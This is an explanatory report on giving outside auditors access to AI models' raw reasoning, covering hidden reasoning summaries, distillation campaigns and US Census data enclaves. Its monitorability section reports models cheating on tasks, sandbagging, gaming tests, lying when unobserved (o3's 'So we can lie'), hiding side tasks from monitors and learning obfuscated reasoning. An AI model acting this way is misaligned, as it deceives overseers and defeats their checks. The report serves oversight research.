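# How independent auditors could read the raw reasoning of AI models when labs publish only summaries

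## How AI labs hide model reasoning, and why

A reasoning model is a large language model (a program that generates text) that writes out its working before it gives an answer. It restates the problem, checks intermediate results, tries approaches and drops those that fail. Researchers call the full text of this working the model's raw reasoning, or its chain of thought, and it can run to many pages.

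The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hide their models' raw reasoning from customers. Customers see either a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version written by a second model, or no reasoning at all. This matters to external evaluators, the people and organizations outside a lab who test its models or check its claims, because raw reasoning can contain signs of misconduct that do not appear in the model's answer. A few evaluators already receive raw reasoning by private arrangement. Whether many more could receive it safely depends on what the companies hide and what they could lose by sharing it.

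### Raw reasoning beside its summary

Suppose a user asks for the smallest whole number that every number from 1 to 20 divides exactly. In an invented example, the raw reasoning might run:

> Need lcm of 1..20. Multiply them all? No, far too big. Use prime powers: 16, 9, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19. 16*9=154. No, 144. *5=720, *7=5040, *11=55440, *13=720720, *17=12252240, *19=232792560. Check 18: 2*9, fine. Check 20: 4*5, fine.

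The summary might then be:

> I took the highest power of each prime that fits within 20, multiplied these together and checked the result.

The user would see the summary and the answer, 232,792,560, but not the abandoned first idea, the arithmetic slip or the details of the check. Those omissions don't matter in an arithmetic problem. But when a model spends hours editing files and running programs, an evaluator may particularly want to read the ideas it abandoned.

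Genuine raw reasoning can be much rougher than this. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported recovering hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through ordinary APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The providers then fixed the flaw. In a blog post of the same name, Willison (2026) quoted the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as it styled a web page: "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css."

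Summaries read quite differently from raw reasoning. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary is in polished first-person sentences ("I want to keep it brief and to the point") and is several times longer than the six-word answer. The hidden text is usually longer than either. OpenAI says it ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning.

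### What a customer receives

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page as of November 2026, describes how the company's Claude models handle a request. Claude first writes its raw reasoning on Anthropic's side. Customers cannot turn this step off on eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A different model then summarizes this reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary.

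The customer's software receives the response in blocks, with a "thinking" block before the answer. The thinking block contains a field for readable text and a signature field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

Customers can control only the readable field. The "display" setting fills it with the summary or leaves it empty, and a newer option, still in beta, shows only the short progress notes that some models write between actions. The field is empty by default on fourteen models, including the whole Claude 5 generation, so developers who don't change the setting see no reasoning, not even a summary. Anthropic states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought."

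The encrypted copy lets Claude resume its reasoning after it stops to wait for the result of a tool call, such as a database search. The customer's software sends the thinking block back unchanged, and Anthropic decrypts the signature to restore the reasoning. The customer thus holds a complete copy that only Anthropic can open. Anthropic bills the customer for every token of raw reasoning, whatever the display setting, so the customer can learn the length of the hidden text from the bill, but nothing else about it.

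Asking Claude directly does not get around this restriction. On six recent models, a request to include the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic also redacts some reasoning passages for safety reasons, and the API returns them as separate encrypted blocks with no readable text. All these limits also apply to evaluators with ordinary accounts.

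By June 2026, OpenAI and Google were hiding their models' reasoning in nearly the same way. OpenAI stated in its guide to GPT-5.5 and related models that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers see a summary only if they ask for one, and for the latest models OpenAI may first require their organisation to verify its identity. Developers who keep their own conversation records can request an encrypted copy of the reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, every reasoning step carries an encrypted signature, and summaries appear only when a developer turns them on. Like OpenAI, Google charges for the full reasoning but returns at most the summary.

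### From open display to empty fields

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding raw reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. At the launch, it said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can reason freely, so it would not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users. It did not want to show the public reasoning that had not been trained in this way. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors in its decision.

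These reasons do not all apply equally to external evaluators. The worry about untrained text is a reason to keep it from the general public, but if anything it favours showing the text to people whose job is to look for manipulation. Protecting a competitive advantage is a reason to withhold the text from anyone who might pass it on, however well qualified they are.

Anthropic, by contrast, showed the model's raw thinking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With the Claude 4 models that May, it began using a smaller model to write summaries, but said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need one. It said much the same about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Summaries have since become standard. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 still give somewhat fuller detail in the first few lines of their summaries, while Claude Mythos Preview summarises from the first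 token. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, less than two years after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new models by default omit even the summary unless the customer requests it.

### Distillation and its reported scale

Much of the competitive worry is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The technique is common and often legitimate, and labs use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But a rival can also distil a lab's model using answers collected through an ordinary-looking account. Raw reasoning is better training data than answers alone, because the new model can learn from the steps as well as the result.

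In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their own models on the outputs of Claude, which it does not sell in China. By its count, the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its response. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

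Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives figures more than ten times as large. This time the company named seven labs and gave totals for five.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
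| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. Of the other two labs, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company, apparently to collect the traffic.

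The total includes both efforts to obtain Claude's reasoning and other uses of the model. Alibaba tried to extract the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Zhipu processed 770,609 exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured. Xiaomi was mainly replaying its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data, and several labs also used Claude as an engineering assistant or as a judge of other models' answers. In a trial by one unnamed lab, Claude rejected the vast majority of more than 12,000 attempts to extract its reasoning. The lab then based a larger campaign on the few attempts that had worked.

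These numbers also call for caution because they all come from Anthropic, whose interest in the matter goes beyond its revenue. It used the February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The account figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that an Alibaba campaign from April 22 to June 5 involved 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the totals cannot simply be added. The number of accounts in the letter is also several times that of the only pool Anthropic sized in September.

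The US government supports the general picture but gives no comparable counts. In September 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms. It named six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's September list; the sixth is StepFun. According to the agencies, the six had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and their more advanced tactics included extracting raw reasoning. It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation is real and that rivals make a particular effort to obtain reasoning. How much they have obtained, and how much it improved their models, is far less certain.

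Hiding the reasoning also does not remove the incentive to copy a model. The February campaigns mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool-use skills, much of which a rival can learn from ordinary answers and actions. Besides hiding reasoning, Anthropic looks for suspicious traffic patterns, bans accounts and asks some users to verify their identity. On its newest models, it also checks that nobody has altered the conversation that precedes a returned block of reasoning.

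Some of these defences can catch evaluators by accident. Anthropic lists high volume, a narrow range of subjects and highly repetitive prompts as signs of a distillation campaign. A safety test that sends a model thousands of variants of one scenario looks much the same. The three agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An evaluator who triggered such a defence from an ordinary account could measure altered answers without knowing it. Serious testing therefore probably requires the lab to know who the tester is, even when the tester would rather stay anonymous.

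### The secrets in a transcript

A transcript is the record of one model run, including its reasoning, actions and results. It can contain several kinds of secrets, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another, though labs tend to talk about protecting transcripts as a single problem.

Reasoning is valuable as training data mainly in bulk. The smallest distillation campaign for which Anthropic gives a total involved over 150,000 exchanges. The company's research suggests that fewer would still bring significant gains, but it has not published a minimum. An evaluator who reads a few hundred transcripts on a screen and copies nothing takes away very little that a competitor could train on, whereas a downloaded archive of a million would be well worth stealing. Limits on volume and copying therefore greatly reduce the risk that a competitor will train on the reasoning. Anthropic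 makes a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it, and the company says such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects.

A single page of reasoning may reveal clues to a lab's training methods or unreleased models. A model might mention an internal tool or describe how it expects a grader to score its work, and a transcript from an unreleased model shows at least that the model exists and some of what it can do. Prose style can also hint at how a model was trained. In 2025, some outside observers noticed that Claude's displayed reasoning was more readable than the stranger text of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, and wondered whether Anthropic relied less on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Capping the number of transcripts does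 little to protect this kind of secret, so the lab has to rely on its choice of readers, what they have promised, and some check of what they publish.

Private data raises a separate problem because it concerns people who are not party to any agreement between the lab and the evaluator. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials in 315,320 reasoning blocks from public code repositories, or about one item in every 570 blocks. The developers who posted these logs did not know what the encrypted parts contained, but they had chosen to make the logs public, so the rate could well be higher in private conversations. Evaluators can mostly avoid the problem by writing their own test prompts, but not when they want to know how a model behaves with real customers or the lab's own staff.

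Dangerous technical content is the hardest to handle by deletion. A model may work through part of a recipe for a weapon, or a way to break into a computer system, and then leave it out of its answer. OpenAI made such passages more likely in o1's reasoning by not training that reasoning to follow its policies, and Anthropic's encrypted safety redactions suggest that it also sees them as a practical risk. A lab could cut these passages before sharing the transcript, but that would remove the evidence from evaluators who are testing for these abilities.

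### Leakage, gatekeeping and lost independence

Before AI labs, other institutions held records that outsiders had good reason to study. The US Census Bureau and Facebook have both given researchers access to confidential data, and the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large online platforms to do so. Their experience, like that of the AI labs in 2026, can be judged by three kinds of failure.

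Leakage occurs when confidential material reaches people who aren't cleared to have it. A reader may abuse access, an intruder may steal an evaluator's files, or a careful scholar may publish a table from which others can work out a name. Labs usually give this risk as their reason for refusing access. It is fairly easy to check against the record by looking at how often outside readers have been the source of a leak.

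Gatekeeping is controlling who gets access, to what and when, in a way that blocks or delays legitimate scrutiny. Some control is unavoidable, and a lab may reasonably turn away an applicant who has no secure place to keep the files. Control becomes gatekeeping when known critics wait longest, when the lab leaves out the decisive records, or when it grants permission only after the model has been on sale for six months. All the secrets described above give labs plausible reasons to refuse access, and outsiders can seldom test those reasons without seeing the disputed material.

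An evaluator is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its conclusions and publish them without the consent of the organization it examines. An evaluator with access to all of a model's raw reasoning can still lack this independence, and may then tell the public only what the lab approves. The contract may let the lab remove passages from the report, or the evaluator may depend on the lab for money or future invitations. Measures to prevent leaks can also reduce independence, because a lab that checks a report for secrets before publication has an opportunity to soften it.

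## What raw reasoning shows that a summary does not

Giving evaluators raw reasoning is worth the risk only if it lets them learn something they could not learn another way. Researchers have good evidence that evaluators can learn more from raw reasoning than from a model's actions and answers alone. The evidence on how it compares with a summary is much weaker, and recent results suggest that even raw reasoning can omit what an evaluator most wants to know.

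### OpenAI's monitorability study

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, typically a second AI model, can tell what a model did or why. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and varied which parts of the transcript the monitor could read.

The evaluations come in three types. In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can find out why the model's behaviour changed. In a process evaluation, they use a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, they test whether the monitor can predict something they can establish independently, such as whether the model cheated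 on a coding task.

A monitor can fail by missing misconduct or by raising false alarms, so the score takes account of both. The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor passes. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out, the score is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

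A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and passes 95% of the innocent ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags every run scores 0, because it passes none of the innocent ones, and one that flags each run with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average.

Intervention evaluations need an extra step, because a change such as adding a hint does not always affect what a model does. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe running each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. With so few runs, a difference can arise by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that never existed. They therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. This correction explained an apparent fall in monitorability during training on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate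 underperformance. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI's announcement shows the gap in charts rather than as a single figure. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". These questions helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning behind the reply as well as the reply itself, so an evaluator who sees only answers cannot fully make up the difference by questioning the model.

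METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, measured a similar gap. It gave models a main task and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing software with a known security flaw. The monitors knew only about the main task, and METR set their thresholds so that they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time without its raw reasoning and 80% of the time with it. The test had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR has corrected these two percentages twice, after first publishing 39% and 92%. The strongest monitors mostly failed when GPT-5 or another agent could do nearly all of the side task in its reasoning and then write down a number or a few words.

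### Cheating and awareness of being tested

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability or is hiding it, and the answers alone may not show which. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose raw reasoning it could also read. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's main measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted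 as success. METR also saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. It did not distinguish findings that depended on the raw reasoning from those it could have made from the model's actions alone, and some of the cheating would have been visible in the actions.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to find in its actions. For OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers ran alignment tests on successive versions of o3. Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, designed the tests. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of training, although that stage included no such tests. In one test, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned, "This indicates they can't check.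 So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

This awareness also affected o3's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the actions would not have known that some of o3's good behaviour depended on its awareness of being tested. Access to summaries alone would not have been enough to run the experiment. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo still found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, at high reasoning effort.

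### What summarizing removes

A summary is likely to leave out hesitations and unusual words, as well as abandoned ideas. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that the hidden reasoning is more detailed than the providers' summaries.

Raw reasoning shows a model's exact words, which may not have their ordinary meanings. During training, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be grading or overseeing it, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice. METR had observed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI found that o3 used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so GPT-5 may not have been mistaken about who was running the tests. A summarizer could easily replace such a word with an ordinary one, or repeat it as if it had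 its ordinary meaning. The reader then couldn't compare hundreds of uses to work out what the word meant to the model.

These are reasons to expect a loss, but nobody seems to have measured it by giving the same monitor the raw and summarized versions of the same runs. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (June 2025) said that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries are to the full reasoning. Two later experiments come fairly close to comparing raw and summarized reasoning in this way.

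METR's side-task test also included Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries. The summaries raised the catch rate for Claude from 72% to 78%, while raw reasoning raised it for GPT-5 from 52% to 80%. METR points out that Claude left less room for improvement because monitors already caught it so often. Even so, raw reasoning eliminated more than half of the misses for GPT-5, while summaries eliminated about a fifth of those for Claude. This is only weak evidence that summaries lose useful information, because the models and the runs differed.

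*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares models' hidden reasoning with reasoning they write out for the user. For some models, one or two features, such as backtracking or an orderly structure, were often enough to tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew that a monitor was reading, it sandbagged undetected in 47% of cases if it reasoned in its output, against 8% if it used hidden reasoning. This result may not apply to summaries, because the model under suspicion wrote both texts, whereas a summary is written by a separate model with no obvious motive to conceal anything. The loss from summarizing has been argued for but not yet measured.

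### Reasoning that omits the cause

Raw reasoning can itself be a poor guide to why a model gave an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to models' questions and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models did so in well under 20% of cases. The paper concludes that a chain of thought is only text that accompanies or follows the computation, and was never really the model's own reasoning.

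That conclusion may be too strong for an evaluator's purposes. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating the reasoning text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long, complicated plan is harder to carry out that way. Guan and colleagues add that a monitor does not need every step. For example, a reader can still follow a long multiplication if the model leaves out 2 × 2 = 4.

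Several results from the second half of 2026 are less comforting. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares explicit cues with the same influences delivered implicitly. The implicit versions still changed the models' behaviour, but the monitor detected them less often. Its detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings and by 11 points in another. Adding instructions that a developer might use to reduce bias made detection even harder and did not remove the influence.

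*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) examines a version of the open model gpt-oss-20b trained to control its own reasoning. Even when it was not told to hide anything, this version was less monitorable than the original on three sets of tasks, apparently because it completed side tasks without mentioning them. Shorter reasoning did not fully explain the difference. When it was told to hide its reasoning, its monitorability score often fell close to zero.

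OpenAI's models have also become harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* reported that the model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This was good news, since a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it either. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. It also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

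An evaluator should give more weight to an incriminating passage than to a clean transcript. A plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, though not conclusive, because a model can overstate what influenced it. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence of safety, and how much weaker depends partly on how the model was trained.

### Accidental training on reasoning

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the grader reads the reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat. Training then rewards the model for not cheating, but also for cheating without writing about it, because both avoid the penalty.

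*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger frontier model and catch it cheating. But when training put too much pressure on that reasoning, models learned to cheat without revealing their intent. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces this in open models, which kept misbehaving while producing harmless-looking reasoning, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from a clean transcript.

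In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed reasoning to graders while training several recent models. It discovered the error with a new automated system that searched past training runs for it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which Redwood Research published after seeing a draft of the disclosure, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found its monitorability score unchanged.

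Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. But the evidence could not exclude a narrow kind of damage. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only there. Since 1.5% of all runs were affected, that would be 15 runs per million. The training was so large that this might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning those goals, without changing the overall monitorability score. The reviewer tentatively put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at 3%.

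To judge this possibility, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but the reviewer wrote that the case would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI was selecting its evidence.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident. Reasoning can also become less informative without being graded directly. Redwood Research notes that a model can inherit the problem by training on an earlier model's outputs, and that rewarding clean answers can change the reasoning behind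 them.

An auditor who receives raw reasoning therefore also needs a record of which graders saw it, how often, and which earlier models supplied training data. METR tried a version of this in 2025, when it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and said the answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading. In its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted OpenAI's practice of not training against reasoning as reassuring. It also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection, and that ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

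### Apollo's case for access to internals

Apollo Research argues that evaluators also need to see a model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while producing text. Its best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Auditors reading only the raw reasoning would have missed most of these signs. Using another method that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of such awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it.

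These tools infer awareness from patterns in the activations, and there is no independent record of what the model "knew" to check them against. Apollo also tests models for the leading labs, so it stands to benefit from wider access. But other researchers have reached a compatible result. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason partly in unreadable internal states. It tested whether monitors could detect when a model relied on a hint, and found that the task type and the level of access to internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was readable.

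Apollo asks for at least raw reasoning, activations, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). If a lab's own evaluations used some other form of access, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent, unless the lab can show that the evaluators don't need it. This access would give evaluators far more sensitive material than transcripts alone. Apollo suggests that they could work with it in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

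## Census research data centers in the United States

Government statistics provides a precedent for the protected, isolated environments that Apollo Research suggests. Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are locked rooms, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve banks, where outside researchers can analyze microdata, the individual answers that people and businesses gave to the US Census Bureau. Researchers cannot take these records out of the room, which makes each center a secure enclave.

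The Census Bureau lists 40 open centers and more than 50 partner organizations. When the 20th center opened, the Census Bureau (2015) counted about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects. The centers also offer data from other federal agencies on subjects such as health and employment.

### The proposal and the benefit test

An economist might want to know whether small factories raise wages after a large competitor opens nearby. Published tables give only totals by area and industry, so she would need the records of individual factories.

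A researcher first contacts the administrator of her nearest center, a Census Bureau employee who helps applicants shape their proposals. The center's executive director must also agree to host her. She then applies through an online portal, the Standard Application Process. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she must list the equations she will estimate, the datasets she will link and the results she expects to take out, and she must explain why public data would not be enough. She may not use the records for legal, regulatory or commercial purposes, and the Bureau expects her not to make specific policy recommendations. It also warns that it might not approve work on sensitive topics or populations.

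Her research must also benefit the Census Bureau. Title 13 of the US Code, which makes census answers confidential, lets the Bureau swear in outsiders only as temporary staff who assist with its own work. Every proposal must therefore show that its "predominant purpose" is likely to benefit the Bureau's programs in at least one of 13 listed ways. Factory records usually contain federal tax information, so the economist must show at least two benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service must also review her request. She might offer to compare wage figures that should match across two surveys, and to assess whether the Bureau should collect some data from individual plants instead of whole firms.

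A researcher's main question does not have to be the one that meets the benefit test. The Census Bureau suggests choosing a benefit that uses the same data preparation as the rest of the research. Meeting the test still adds work, including annual progress reports, at least one working paper and a technical report detailed enough for Bureau staff to reproduce the benefit.

At least two subject specialists then review the proposal, and other staff check policy, data availability and the risk of disclosure. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, the Bureau decides within 12 weeks, not counting reviews by other agencies. One of its seven criteria, whether the project supports the Bureau's ability to maintain public trust and credibility, is vague enough to justify refusing almost anything controversial.

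### The oath and the enclave

Once the Bureau approves the project, the economist can apply for special sworn status. She gives fingerprints and details of her past homes, jobs and foreign travel, and attends an interview. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months. She then swears an oath to protect the data for life. If she discloses confidential information, she faces the same penalties as a Bureau employee, which the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists as a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

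The researcher works at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive that connects to the Census Bureau's central servers, so no data files are kept in the room. The network has no email or internet, and she may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick. Her handwritten notes must stay in the room. She can't discuss unreleased results outside it, even with a sworn colleague on the same project, and casual browsing of the records is illegal.

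These barriers have gaps. Researchers may keep a phone with them to play downloaded music, as long as they do not call, text or go online, and a phone usually has a camera. The enclave makes it very hard to take out a whole dataset, but it relies on the oath to stop someone from photographing a screen or remembering a number. An enclave for raw reasoning would rely on an oath in the same way when an evaluator read a few pages.

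### Output review

After a year, the economist has a table of results. Before she can take it out, it must pass output review, which the Bureau calls disclosure avoidance review. She submits the table, a memo describing the samples behind it, and supporting statistics on how many factories and firms contributed to each estimate. The center's administrator checks the request first, then a disclosure avoidance officer does. Riskier requests go to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. She should allow about six weeks for the review, and the Bureau emails her the results once it has cleared them.

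A result can expose a business without naming it. Suppose three factories have payrolls of $900,000, $80,000 and $5,000, and a researcher wants to publish the total, $985,000. The owner of the second factory could subtract its own payroll and conclude that the largest factory pays at most $905,000, which is within 0.6% of the actual figure. Under the p-percent rule, the Census Bureau blocks a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within p percent. The Bureau keeps some of the parameters in its rules secret and treats revealing them as a disclosure in itself.

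Reviewers must also consider what a reader could work out by combining results. For example, subtracting the total for all but the newest factories from the total for all factories gives the total for the newest. The economist must also supply statistics for these implied groups. If she releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one for every 30 people or firms in it, the Bureau requires further review. It keeps a running count, so she can't avoid this by splitting her request. She can get a faster review if she releases only whether each effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

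This review leaves her free to reach her own conclusions. The Bureau checks her results for confidentiality and project scope, and it requires a disclaimer that the views are hers alone. But if she notices something unexpected in the data, she needs permission to pursue it, and the Bureau says it rarely expands a project's scope and never does so more than twice. It also withholds her final results until she has certified what benefits the project produced.

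### Waiting, cost and unequal access

If the Bureau's review takes the full 12 weeks, the economist waits six to seven months between applying and starting work, even if the tax authorities cause no delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* gives an expected time of 24 weeks for applications through the portal, or longer if outside bodies such as state governments must also approve. Such a wait may be tolerable for a project that typically lasts three to five years, but it is much less so for testing AI models, because a newer model can come out within months. METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

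A researcher's costs depend on whose data she uses and where she works. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, the Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly, but the institutions that host the centers reimburse it for staff and output review and may pass on the cost. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for a sworn status application. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national economic accounts, planned to charge $7,744 for the first year of projects approved in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Linking a researcher's own data on individuals to the Census Bureau's costs at least $25,000 per dataset, as of fiscal year 2024.

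Access also depends on where researchers live and work. All applicants, including US citizens, must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and have the backing of a US institution. They lose their sworn status if they work abroad for three months or more. Some projects allow remote access, but those using tax information do not, and new researchers must start in a center. Researchers who live far from a center may therefore have to travel to one for years.

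Access depends on a researcher's institution as much as on distance. America's DataHub (2023) describes how universities and other hosts pay for an on-site administrator, who helps researchers at the host and at nearby dues-paying institutions find data, refine their research questions and prepare proposals. A researcher at a small college outside such a consortium may have to pay for access individually. A low refusal rate would not prove that access was fair, because some people probably give up before they apply.

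The common portal, which Congress called for in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, gives applicants a single catalog and application form for 16 federal statistical agencies and units. But each agency still applies its own rules. The University of Michigan's *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau* notes that other federal statistical agencies don't require a benefit statement. The portal also didn't create a right of access. The Bureau tells researchers that nobody has a "right" to sworn status and that admitting them serves its own agenda.

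The network is still growing in 2026, but the agencies that support it have lost capacity. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) finds that federal statistical agencies have had substantially fewer staff, less purchasing power and significant gaps in leadership since early 2025. Bureau employees handle almost every stage of a project, so these losses could easily lengthen the waits.

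### Disclosure by the Bureau itself

In the best-documented breaches of census confidentiality, the Census Bureau gave information to other parts of the government. *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) traces this history. During the First World War, the Justice Department obtained census information to investigate draft evasion. During the Second World War, Congress allowed the government to use census data for the conduct of the war, and the Bureau's director cooperated readily.

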